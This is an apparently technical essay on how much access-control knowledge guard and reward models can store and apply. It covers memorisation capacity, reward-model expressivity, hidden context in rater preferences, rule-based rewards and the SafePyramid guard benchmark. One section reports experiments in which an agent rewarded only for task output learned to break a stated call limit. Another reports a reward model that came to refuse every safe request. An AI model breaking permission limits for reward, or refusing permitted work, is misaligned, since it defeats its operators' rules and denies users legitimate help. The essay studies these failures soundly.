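The figure of 2 bits comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, about 47 bits per person, so that a model could learn them only by memorising. They then trained language models from scratch on the biographies and used each model's accuracy to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored. Models of many widths and depths levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter.

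The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to reach that rate. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. If permissions behave the same way and each training example shows one cell, memorising a patternless million-cell matrix at the full rate would take about a billion examples. The cost of training might well become prohibitive for a developer before the size of the model does.

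In the same experiments, rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Starting each useful text with a special marker reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Most guards begin as language models trained on general text, so they probably have less capacity left for a care list than their size suggests.

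Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences of tokens and measured how much each model would shorten a compressed copy of the data. The saving grew with the amount of data until the model reached its capacity. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The estimate may be higher than the 2 bits found with biographies because a model trained on biographies must also learn to read varied English sentences, while random sequences contain nothing else to learn.

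*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and uses that range to estimate the size of closed models from the facts they know. The choice within this range matters little for permissions, because even at 3.6 bits, the patternless million-by-million matrix takes about 280 billion parameters, far too many for a compact guard.

These studies all measured storage of facts or random strings. Extending their results to permissions is a reasonable inference, because "Nurse Baker may open Mr Dunn's record" has the same form as "Anya was born in Princeton". But a birth date carries about 16 bits, whereas a permission carries at most one. A network storing permissions therefore has to distinguish many more inputs to store the same number of bits, and none of these studies measured how that affects capacity. The rate for permissions could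 be lower than 2 bits per parameter.

### When the width grows only with the logarithm

In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues reported measurements that seemed to contradict the idea that storage grows in proportion to parameters. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (2026), they looked for the smallest transformer that could memorise a given set of facts perfectly. Each fact was a triple such as (Paris, capital of, France), with the last item drawn at random. The 11 sets ranged from 45 to 49,920 triples. A network passed only if it answered every training question correctly for 50 consecutive steps within a limit of 40,000, with each step using the whole set. For every set, the researchers ran a long automated search for the best training settings and repeated each trial with three random seeds.

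The width of the network (the length of its internal vectors) had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts N:

width ≈ 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

A thousandfold increase in facts raised the required width from about 3 to 19. Statistical tests rejected both a linear and a power-law relationship. If the same formula held for a trillion facts, a width of about 66 would be enough, and the patternless million-by-million matrix would seem easy to store.

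However, the width leaves out where most of the parameters are. A language model has an embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in its vocabulary. Basareh's group gave every entity its own token, so the table gained rows as the number of facts grew. Their own breakdown shows the effect:

| Facts | Smallest width | Share of parameters in the embedding table | Bits per parameter, without the table | Bits per parameter, with the table |
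|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.33 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.00 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.33 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.00 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The counting bound rules out 151.6 bits per parameter, because no parameter in such a network has that many bits. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table. With the table included, the six largest sets give between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, almost exactly what Allen-Zhu and Li found. The two studies' estimates of total network size therefore match, although their estimates of the necessary width differ.

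Another experiment by Basareh and colleagues supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but shrank the vocabulary from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. With fewer rows in the embedding table, the width needed rose from 6 to 45. The network then had about 33,600 parameters and stored about 1.8 bits in each.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, explain how a narrow network can do this. In their construction, each person's vector contains the answers to all the questions about that person, side by side, and a small network selects the answer to the question being asked. For R kinds of question about N people, each vector needs a length of order R log N. The total number of parameters is about the same as in designs that store the facts elsewhere.

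They also checked that training produces this arrangement. After training, they froze the small network, replaced all the facts with new random ones, and recomputed only the people's vectors. The frozen network answered many questions about the new facts correctly, so it must have learned a general way of selecting answers. When they fixed the people's vectors at random values and trained everything else, they needed vectors of length 512 to store 16 facts about each of 4,096 people, compared with 128 when the vectors could adapt.

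A compact guard usually can't use this trick for its staff list. It reads names as sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so hiring a nurse doesn't add a row to the embedding table. Basareh and colleagues did not test whether the logarithmic law holds when the embedding table has a fixed size, so their result gives no reason to expect a small guard to store a trillion arbitrary permissions.

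The experiments do give a good reason to be careful about concluding that a network is too small. When Basareh's group tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, with the same facts and architecture as before, the necessary width grew roughly as N^0.75, and the number of parameters outside the embedding table grew roughly as N^1.5. Anyone who had seen only those runs would have blamed the network's size for a training problem.

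Tuning also affected whether the networks benefited from patterns. Some of the sets contained symmetric relations, where "A is a sibling of B" always comes with "B is a sibling of A". From 360 facts upwards, well-tuned networks could store these sets with less width than random ones, but networks with limited tuning needed just as much. Similarly, a hospital's roles could in principle make its permission matrix more compact to store, but a badly trained guard might still memorise each cell separately.

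### A thousand parameters for a million cells

A theorem in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) seems to contradict the counting bound. It shows that a transformer can memorise any labels for N inputs with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the inputs are not too close together. A matrix with a million cells could then be stored in about 1,000 parameters, compared with the earlier estimate of 500,000 at 2 bits per parameter.

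The construction can use so few parameters because each one is stored to high precision, with about √N bits. A million cells take about 1,000 parameters of about 1,000 bits each, for a total of about a million bits, which is the minimum set by the counting bound. Kajitsuka and Sato note this and conclude that their network is as small as possible in bits, up to logarithmic factors.

The method builds on work by Vardi and colleagues on simpler networks. They divide the N inputs into about √N groups and write each group's labels one after another as the digits of one very long binary number, which is stored as a parameter. Given an input, the early layers find its group and the later layers unpack the number digit by digit until they reach the right label. The network is only 12 units wide but has about √N layers, because the unpacking takes many steps. Kajitsuka and Sato add a self-attention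 layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. It averages the tokens into a number that identifies the whole input, so input length hardly affects the parameter count.

No practical guard can work this way, because parameters on ordinary hardware don't have 1,000 bits each. Vardi's group also showed that with only B bits per parameter, the network needs about N/B parameters, again ignoring logarithmic factors. At any fixed precision, the number of parameters therefore grows in proportion to the number of cells. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, add that the high-precision constructions are unwieldy and that a network restricted to low precision cannot learn them.

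### How a layer of weights holds a table

The design that Nichani and colleagues propose instead, an associative memory, works with ordinary precision. Suppose a network has to remember which nurse looks after each patient. Each patient x has a random vector e_x of length 1, and each nurse y has a random vector u_y. For every patient, multiply each entry of the nurse's vector by each entry of the patient's vector, which gives a square grid of numbers, and add all the grids together. In symbols, with f(x) for the nurse of patient x, the sum is the matrix

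M = Σ u_f(x) e_xᵀ.

To look up Mr Dunn's nurse, the network multiplies M by Mr Dunn's vector. The result is

M e_Dunn = u_f(Dunn) + Σ (e_x · e_Dunn) u_f(x), where the sum runs over all the other patients.

The first term is the vector of the right nurse. The rest is interference from the other patients, which stays small because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. The network then picks the nurse whose vector has the largest inner product with the result. If the vectors have d entries, the matrix has d² parameters and can hold about d² associations, up to logarithmic factors. Exactly perpendicular vectors would eliminate the interference, but there can be only d of them, so the matrix can store far more associations if some interference is allowed.

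This theorem assumes that every input has a different answer. Nichani's group warn that without this assumption, the capacity of such a matrix can drop from about d² to d. A table of permissions has only two answers, yes and no, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. A network could avoid this problem by storing something more distinctive, such as the responsible nurse's name, and comparing it with the requester's name, but it would have to learn to do so.

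In a real transformer, much of the storage seems to happen in the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, constructed the weights of such a layer directly, without training. One part of the layer turns each input into a short code for its answer, and the other expands the code into the answer's full vector. This layer needs between 5 and 150 times fewer parameters than the feed-forward design of Nichani's group. The paper also restates the counting bound for tables with more than two possible answers. With a fixed number of bits per parameter, storing answers for K inputs with V possible answers requires on the order of K log V parameters. For yes-or-no answers, this is again proportional to the number of cells.

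Storing a table is not quite the same as being able to use it. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, trained a feed-forward layer to hold a set of facts and inserted it into a transformer. The layer gave the right answer to every exact query, but the transformer still made mistakes, because its attention layer passed on slightly distorted queries. Accuracy recovered only when the right answer beat the others by a comfortable margin. For a layer with m internal units and vectors of d entries that stores F facts, they prove that their construction has a margin of at least

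1 − C √(F log F / (md)),

where C is a constant and the vectors are random. Each added fact lowers this guarantee. As with sign rank, a table that only just fits can leave no room for noise, so a guard needs some spare capacity beyond the minimum.

Stored tables are also hard to change, which matters in a hospital where nurses move between wards. Garcia's group compared ways of editing facts in small transformers, using a score that rewards correct edits and penalises side effects. When 10% of the facts changed, the best earlier methods, which adjust the existing weights, scored as low as about 30%. Replacing the whole feed-forward layer with a newly built one scored close to 100%.

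Checking some permissions takes several lookups in a row. To decide whether a nurse may open a record, a guard might have to find the patient's consultant, then the consultant's ward, then the nurse in charge of that ward. Ravfogel and colleagues studied such chains with facts like "the mother of the wife of x". They describe how a transformer can answer in a single pass, either by using feed-forward layers whose width grows with the total number of stored facts or by storing the answers to all possible chains in each person's vector. With 10 relations and chains of three links, each vector needs room for 1,000 answers, compared with 10 for single lookups. A counting argument shows that the sizes required at these two extremes are close to the minimum possible. If the model is allowed to write down each intermediate answer, however, every link becomes a separate lookup, and the vectors need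 to be only about as long as they would be for single lookups.

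## What can a single reward number express when the rule depends on context?

A reward model gives each response a single number, which can express any permission matrix if it can depend on the whole prompt and the network has enough capacity to compute it. Suppose the prompt names the nurse and the record, and the two possible responses are to show the record or to withhold it. In every allowed cell of the matrix, showing gets a reward of 1 and withholding gets 0, and in every forbidden cell the rewards are reversed. Training compares only responses to the same prompt, so the rewards in one cell never conflict with those in another. The difficulties lie mostly in the comparisons the model learns from.

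### Three responses in a cycle

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study the usual reward model, an encoder with a thin scoring head on top. Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = average of −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where x is the prompt, y⁺ is the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ is the one that the rater rejected.

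The encoder reads the prompt and the response together, so the reward can depend on the combination of nurse and record. But it reads the two responses in separate runs, and the model compares them only by subtracting one reward from the other. The difference is an additive score for the two responses, with a limit much like that of the additive score for nurses and records.

Dong and colleagues show the limit with three responses to one prompt. The first beats the second in two thirds of comparisons, the second beats the third in two thirds, and the third beats the first in two thirds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of two thirds corresponds to a reward difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three rewards would have to satisfy

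r₁ − r₂ = 0.69, r₂ − r₃ = 0.69 and r₃ − r₁ = 0.69.

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to 2.08, so no three rewards can satisfy all the equations. The best choice is to give all three responses the same reward, which predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. A larger network would not help, because it would still have to produce three numbers.

### What a richer encoder changes

The main result of Dong and colleagues concerns the excess loss, which is the gap between the reward model's loss and that of an ideal predictor that knows exactly what share of raters prefers each response in every pair. Let p be the true share that prefers y to y′. Let q be the average of p over all the pairs that the encoder cannot tell apart from this one. The reward model predicts σ(Δr), where Δr is the difference between the two rewards. Then

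excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ q) + average of KL(q ‖ σ(Δr)),

where KL(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). This quantity measures how badly the probability b predicts an event whose true probability is a, and it is zero when the two are equal.

The first term is the loss from merging, which occurs when the encoder gives the same vector to responses that raters treat differently. The second is the loss from preferences that a single reward number cannot express. The split is exact because ln(p/σ(Δr)) equals ln(p/q) + ln(q/σ(Δr)). Within a group of pairs that the encoder maps to the same vectors, q and σ(Δr) are constant, so averaging over the group replaces p with q in the second term.

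In the three-response example, suppose two yes-or-no features describe each response, with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An encoder that keeps only the first feature merges the first and third responses. Any reward built on it must predict 50% for that pair, although the first response wins only a third of the time. The second response loses to one of the merged responses as often as it beats the other, so its average against them is also 50%. The excess loss is 0.057 per pair of different responses, all from merging. An encoder that keeps both features distinguishes all three responses, which exposes the cycle. The best rewards still predict 50% for every pair, so the excess loss is again 0.057, but it now comes entirely from the cycle.

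Dong and colleagues measured both terms on synthetic preferences and on three real datasets of joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. For the real data, they took vectors from two small pretrained text encoders. They gradually increased the number of dimensions, fitting one score to each group of items that the encoder could not separate. With more dimensions, the merging loss fell and the ranking cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which suggests that more capacity can hurt when raters disagree. The same two-term split applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

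This finding needs care because a more detailed encoder can reproduce every reward that a coarser version of it allows if the head ignores the extra detail. With the best possible head, the total excess loss therefore cannot rise as the encoder gains detail. The part due to ranking can grow by no more than the part due to merging shrinks, and in the three-response example the two changes cancel exactly. The total can rise only if the fit is imperfect or the head is restricted. Dong and colleagues' theorem about these two parts does restrict the head, by limiting how far apart two rewards may be, and the limit changes with the encoder. More capacity may still hurt training in practice, but it does not make a good reward impossible to express.

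Repeated training may not find the best balance either. In another experiment with synthetic data, each round fitted the reward and then shifted the mix of responses towards those with high rewards. The total excess loss grew over ten rounds. Dong and colleagues also prove that this process can settle only where every response in the data has the same reward, so the reward model no longer ranks them.

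People can reasonably disagree about jokes and sushi, but raters who know all the facts and apply a written access policy correctly give the same verdict, so their comparisons contain no cycles. When comparisons under a safety rule contradict each other, the more likely cause is a fact that the raters knew but that is missing from the reward model's input.

### When the prompt leaves out the deciding fact

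*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which some raters comparing responses to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number. That number would not have helped users in other regions. A reward model trained on these choices could easily learn to reward the US number for everyone.

When the deciding fact is missing, the error floor applies and the reward model can only learn an average across contexts. If raters want the assistant to show a record in 70% of contexts and withhold it in the rest, the best-fitting model scores showing the record higher than withholding it by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in every context.

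The average can behave more strangely with three or more responses. *Distributional preference learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) studied such hidden context and, according to Dong and colleagues, showed that the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, which is in effect the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. This happens because, at the lowest loss, each response's predicted win rates must add up to the same total as its win rates in the data. A higher reward raises the predicted total, so the response with the best average record gets the highest reward.

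Suppose 60% of questions about the maximum dose of morphine come from hospital wards and 40% from an app for patients, and the prompt does not record which. For the wards, raters rank stating the dose first, referring the user to a pharmacist second, and a bare refusal last. For the app, they rank the referral first, the refusal second, and the dose last.

| Response | Wins against dose | Wins against referral | Wins against refusal | Average |
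|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the dose | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Refer to a pharmacist | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refuse | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the referral first, even though 60% of raters prefer the response that states the maximum dose. It predicts that raters prefer the referral to the dose 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. If the training data had contained no refusals, the model would have ranked the dose first. Including refusals in the dataset therefore changes whether patients see the maximum dose in the app, even though no rater ranked a refusal first.

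Pairwise choices also don't record how much is at stake. Stating the dose in the app could be dangerous, while an unnecessary referral on a ward may delay a nurse by only a minute. An expected-utility calculation would account for this difference, but each comparison counts as one vote. Dong and colleagues report that Siththaranjan's group found the same contrast, in that hidden context can lead to results very different from those of expected utility.

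Adding the word "ward" or "app" to the prompt solves the problem in this example, because each prompt then has its own consistent ranking and a single reward model can express both. Added context can also remove a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another third 2, 3, 1 and the rest 3, 1, 2. Overall, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with two thirds of the raters, as in the example from Dong and colleagues. If the three groups work on different kinds of ward, naming the ward in the prompt gives each kind a consistent ranking. If the groups only have different tastes, this won't work, because no fact about the request distinguishes them.

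The training data must also include pairs in which the same response is preferred in one context and rejected in another, much like the pairs of questions about a single text that Mistral AI used to train Shieldstral. If every comparison about morphine comes from a hospital ward, the model can't learn from those comparisons how the word "app" should change the reward.

When added context does not resolve a disagreement, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points to pairwise preference models, which do not assume that preferences form a ranking. Such a model can take both responses as input and directly predict which one wins, so it can represent a cycle. But it does not give each response its own number, so a developer choosing among many responses needs another rule for combining the comparisons.

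### Is a reward simpler than the behaviour it rewards?

Swamy and colleagues also argue that judging a response is often easier than writing one, so a reward model can be simpler than the policy, the model that writes the responses. This favours small reward models.

A developer can train a policy directly on people's preferences, or use the preferences to train a reward model and then train the policy on that model's scores. The second route usually works better, even though it adds no new information about what people want. To investigate why, Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes on summarisation, using the same preference data, starting model and training method (DPO). For the second route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, and the reward model picked the best and the worst as a new training pair. This route produced better summaries throughout the main experiments.

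Their explanation is that the data are enough to learn a simple reward model but not to learn a complicated policy directly. The reward model then narrows the search to policies that do well by a simple standard. The size of the reward model made little difference, as this would suggest. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose almost equally good summaries from a set of samples, and a much larger one did not discernibly improve them.

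Swamy and colleagues then tried to eliminate the advantage. With two-word summaries, which are barely harder to write than to judge, the reward model improved the win rate by at most about 1%. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference summary. The reward model then brought no improvement. To judge by ROUGE-L, a model needs a table of the reference summaries, and it could copy the ideal answer from that table.

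A care list with no pattern resembles the ROUGE-L case. The reward model has to store the list if the prompt does not include it. Deciding whether to show a record is also no harder than judging that decision, because anyone who can judge it can also make it. The argument for small reward models holds best when the response is long, the facts are in the input and the check is short, such as checking that a long discharge letter never names another patient.

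Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this explanation. A language model can serve as its own reward model without a scoring head. The implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π is the probability that the model gives the response after training, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a fixed positive number. Implicit reward models tend to rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than explicit ones, which use a head. Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to the need to learn a more complicated object, in effect the writer itself.

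Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can score responses correctly without learning to generate correct ones. It can give every correct response a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one, while its chance of generating a correct response grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ/β is 3, that factor is about 20, so a chance of one in a billion becomes at most one in 50 million. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Finding such a route is generally much harder than checking one. As an implicit reward model, a language model with 1 billion parameters reached 99.3% accuracy on unseen comparisons, compared with 98.0% for the explicit version, but it generated no correct routes.

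The model in the experiment could judge but not write, which is compatible with the idea that judging can be easier. Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on a response's exact wording. A developer whose implicit reward model fails on paraphrases should therefore try a scoring head before a larger network.

### Rules that span several actions

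Some rules concern a series of actions, none of which is right or wrong by itself. Many reinforcement-learning systems use a Markov reward, which scores each step from the current state and action alone and then adds up the scores. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no such reward can express. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state contains only the agent's position.

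Another of their examples has the same form as the four-cell permission rule. Suppose a patient should get one dose of a drug overnight, on either the evening round or the morning round. The reward for the evening is e₁ if the agent gives the dose and e₀ if it does not, and the morning rewards are m₁ and m₀. The two acceptable plans earn e₁ + m₀ and e₀ + m₁. Giving two doses earns e₁ + m₁, and giving none earns e₀ + m₀. The two acceptable plans have the same total reward as the two unacceptable ones, so at least one unacceptable plan must earn at least as much as an acceptable one.

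Adding one fact to the state, whether the patient has already had the dose, makes the rule easy to express. A reward model that reads the whole transcript also avoids the limit, because its score need not be a sum over separate steps. But long histories are harder to learn from, since the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways to specify an objective, including formulas about the order of events and rewards with a small memory. They argue that none of the 17 can express everything the others can and is also easy to optimise with current techniques.

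### Building the score from simple statements

In 2024, Mu and colleagues took the rule out of the learned reward model and wrote it down as a formula. Their rule-based reward starts with a list of simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model acts as the grader and estimates the probability f that each statement is true. The total reward is

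R = R_helpful + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N,

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model that learned only about helpfulness, and the weights w say how much each statement counts.

A firm refusal is right when someone asks for malware but wrong when someone asks for a summary of a historical text about hate speech. Mu and colleagues therefore first sort requests by whether they call for a firm refusal, an empathetic refusal or full help, and each kind has its own rules.

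Even within one kind of request, a plain weighted sum, like any additive score, cannot express a rule that a response should contain both an apology and a refusal or neither. Mu and colleagues also include features that multiply several probabilities, such as the probability that a response meets every condition for an ideal refusal. These products let the score depend on combinations.

Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop, and the team labelled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. In a human evaluation, 97.3% of the resulting model's responses contained no unsafe content, and it avoided needless refusals on 97.0% of safe requests. A model trained on human safety comparisons scored 100% and 84.7% on the same two measures. The F1 score, which balances the two, was 97.1 for the rule-based model and 91.7 for the other.

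An earlier version of the human-feedback model refused every safe request in the evaluation. Too few comparisons for safe requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons, but this gap was enough to cause the refusals. Mu and colleagues corrected it by adding low-rated refusals of safe requests to the data. Someone judging the first reward model by its behaviour might have concluded that it was too small to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

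The formula is tiny, but it relies on a much larger grader. Average accuracy on the individual statements was 43.8% for the smallest grader, 68.1% and 74.8% for the two in between, and 93.6% for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. Small models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of the size a grader needs today. The method works better for rules that people can break down into clear statements than for subjective qualities such as good writing.

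### When the reward pays for breaking the rule

A reward that perfectly measures useful work can still train an agent to break an access rule. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks in which an agent could reach its goal within the rules but would get a higher reward by breaking them. In one task, the agent had to complete computing jobs with a limited number of calls to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but the software let the agent exceed it, and the agent could get more real work done with extra calls.

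Shen trained a model with 4 billion parameters on these tasks in two ways. One version received the task reward alone. The other lost a fixed penalty λ if it broke a rule at any point. The penalty makes obedience the best plan only if

λ > (best reward with a violation) − (best reward without one).

For instance, if the best lawful plan earns 0.7 and the best unlawful one earns 1.0, λ must exceed 0.3. Shen set λ to 1. Ordinary code checked the record of the agent's actions for violations, so the experiment did not need a learned reward model to detect them.

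Shen gave the agent the same jobs with a small allowance and with a large one, to test whether it had learned the rule or just learned to make fewer calls.

| Outcome | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small allowance: broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Small allowance: reached the goal lawfully | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Large allowance: made lawful use of the extra calls | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

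The penalised agent used more calls when it had permission and mostly stayed within the limit when it did not. All three versions had the same number of parameters and received the same instructions, so neither model size nor missing context explains why one of them broke the rule so often. That version was rewarded for the work it did, whether or not it had permission.

Conflicts of this kind can have an effect even when they are uncommon. When only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, the agent trained on the task reward alone still broke the rule for profit in 97.9% of attempts on the service-call task after 128 training updates. Adding the penalty after an agent had learned to break the rules reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

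The penalised agent also did better on new tasks in which the rules changed partway through. On 32 tasks where the evidence required for a release changed, it finished lawfully in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on the task reward alone. Both agents did worse when an approval itself created new obligations, such as a need for fresh evidence. The penalised agent finished lawfully in 62.5% of those attempts and the other agent in 27.1%. The penalty is all-or-nothing, so an agent that has already broken one rule incurs no further penalty for breaking another.

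## How well do guard models apply rules with exceptions and conditions?

Guard models that read a written policy apply single rules fairly well, but in benchmarks from 2026 they did much worse when one rule changed the effect of another. One guard recovered most of the lost accuracy when researchers gathered the relevant rules for it, which suggests it had trouble combining rules rather than understanding them. The mathematical limits on what a network can work out in a single pass concern policies far more deeply nested than those in the benchmarks.

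### Three rules and twelve cases

The hospital's base rule, exception and condition fit into a short policy:

1. A nurse may open a record only if the patient is in her care.
2. In an emergency, a nurse may open the record of a patient who is not in her care, provided she enters a reason.
3. If a record contains psychiatric notes, the nurse also needs the patient's written consent.

Together, the three rules amount to the formula

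allowed = (in her care OR (emergency AND reason)) AND (no psychiatric notes OR consent).

The table gives the verdict for every combination of facts.

| | No psychiatric notes | Psychiatric notes, with consent | Psychiatric notes, without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In her care | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Not in her care, no emergency | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Not in her care, emergency, reason entered | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
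| Not in her care, emergency, no reason | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

A guard that applies only rule 1 gets nine of the twelve cells right, and a guard that blocks everything gets eight. The first guard would score even higher on real requests, because nurses mostly open ordinary records of their own patients. A test of exceptions and conditions therefore needs many cases where they change the verdict.

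A guard model can reach the correct verdict even when it misses a rule. Suppose a nurse asks for the psychiatric record of someone else's patient without consent, and there is no emergency. She breaks rules 1 and 3, but a guard that misses rule 3 still blocks her request. The mistake shows only if the guard has to list every rule she broke.

Some mistakes come from how the policy is written. Rule 2 as written waives only rule 1, so the guard has to keep an unconscious patient's psychiatric records closed even in an emergency, because the patient cannot give written consent. If the hospital meant emergencies to waive rule 3 as well, it will see this as an error. It would then need to write a clearer rule, since a larger guard would not help.

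### The SafePyramid benchmark

In SafePyramid, which Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, the guard reads a conversation between a user and a chatbot, along with a policy, and must name every rule that the chatbot violated. SafePyramid contains 1,000 invented conversations, averaging about 13 turns, in ten domains, including privacy, fraud and defamation. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 distinct rules.

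At level 0, each rule stands alone. About half are distractors, meaning they share the conversation's topic but nothing in the conversation triggers them. For example, a rule may forbid the chatbot from recommending that anyone publish exact coordinates, and the user and chatbot may discuss location data without the chatbot giving that advice.

Level 1 adds exceptions and conditions. In one conversation, a user with a deadline and an impatient editor wants to use a named person's social-media posts. The time pressure triggers an exception that waives one of the base rules but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers give clearance. The chatbot does not, so it violates the exception instead of the base rule. The user's claim that the work is only research, together with a question about location data, also triggers a condition that requires written consent.

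Level 2 keeps this structure but states the rules in terms from a fictional framework that the policy defines, so a model cannot rely on what it learned about harm in training.

Language models wrote and labeled the benchmark. Grok 4.1 wrote the conversations, GPT-5.4 the level 0 policies, Gemini 3.1 Pro the level 1 policies, and Claude Opus 4.6 the level 2 policies. For each policy, the other three models answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about every rule, citing evidence from the conversation, and their majority vote decided whether the chatbot had violated the rule. Human experts then reviewed random samples in two rounds and agreed with the models more than 90% of the time. The experts removed any case they disputed or found ambiguous.

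This procedure has some weaknesses. Because a different model wrote each level, part of the difference in scores between levels may come from the change of writer. Nobody measured how trained people score on the same task. A few wrong labels could also lower scores substantially when a guard must get the whole list right. If 2% of the labels were wrong, even a perfect guard would match the recorded list for a 33-rule policy only about half the time.

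Zhang and colleagues tested ten frontier models at their highest available reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 had the best average score and found the exact set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases at level 0, 35.3% at level 1 and 12.9% at level 2. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better at level 0 (58.1%) and level 2 (13.7%) but worse at level 1 (30.4%). These figures exclude cases that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5. They date from June 2026, so newer models may well do better.

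The policies get longer from level to level, and this alone makes an exact match less likely. If a guard judges each of K rules correctly with probability a, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole list right with probability a^K. Solving for a gives the accuracy per rule that would produce each observed result:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
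| Average number of violated rules | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5: exact matches | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5: implied accuracy per rule | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120 billion parameters): exact matches | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120 billion parameters): implied accuracy per rule | 94% | 87% | 83% |

By this estimate, the longer policies could account for all of GPT-5.5's decline from level 0 to level 1. The estimate is rough because some of the added rules may be easy and because a mistake about an exception often causes a mistake about its base rule. The decline for OpenAI's guard is much too steep for length alone to explain, since its implied error rate per rule more than doubles when exceptions and conditions appear.

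### Judging one rule at a time

An exact match is a harsh standard, so Zhang and colleagues also use a graded score, the rule matching rate. It checks each list at four thresholds, τ = 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. A list passes at threshold τ if the number of rules it misses and the number it wrongly includes are each at most (1 − τ) times the number of rules actually violated. The score is the share of the four checks that the list passes, averaged over all cases and multiplied by 100. For a case with six violated rules, a perfect list scores 100. A list with one missing rule, one wrong rule or one of each scores 50, and anything worse scores 0.

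Most of the guards could not produce a list at all, because they can judge only one question at a time. For them, the researchers ran a per-rule evaluation, in which the guard judges a single rule with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered, and a program combines the answers into a list. In the per-policy evaluation, the guard reads the whole policy and writes the list itself. Three models took both tests, with these graded scores:

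| Model | Evaluation | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | Whole policy | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | One rule at a time | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | Whole policy | 55.7 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
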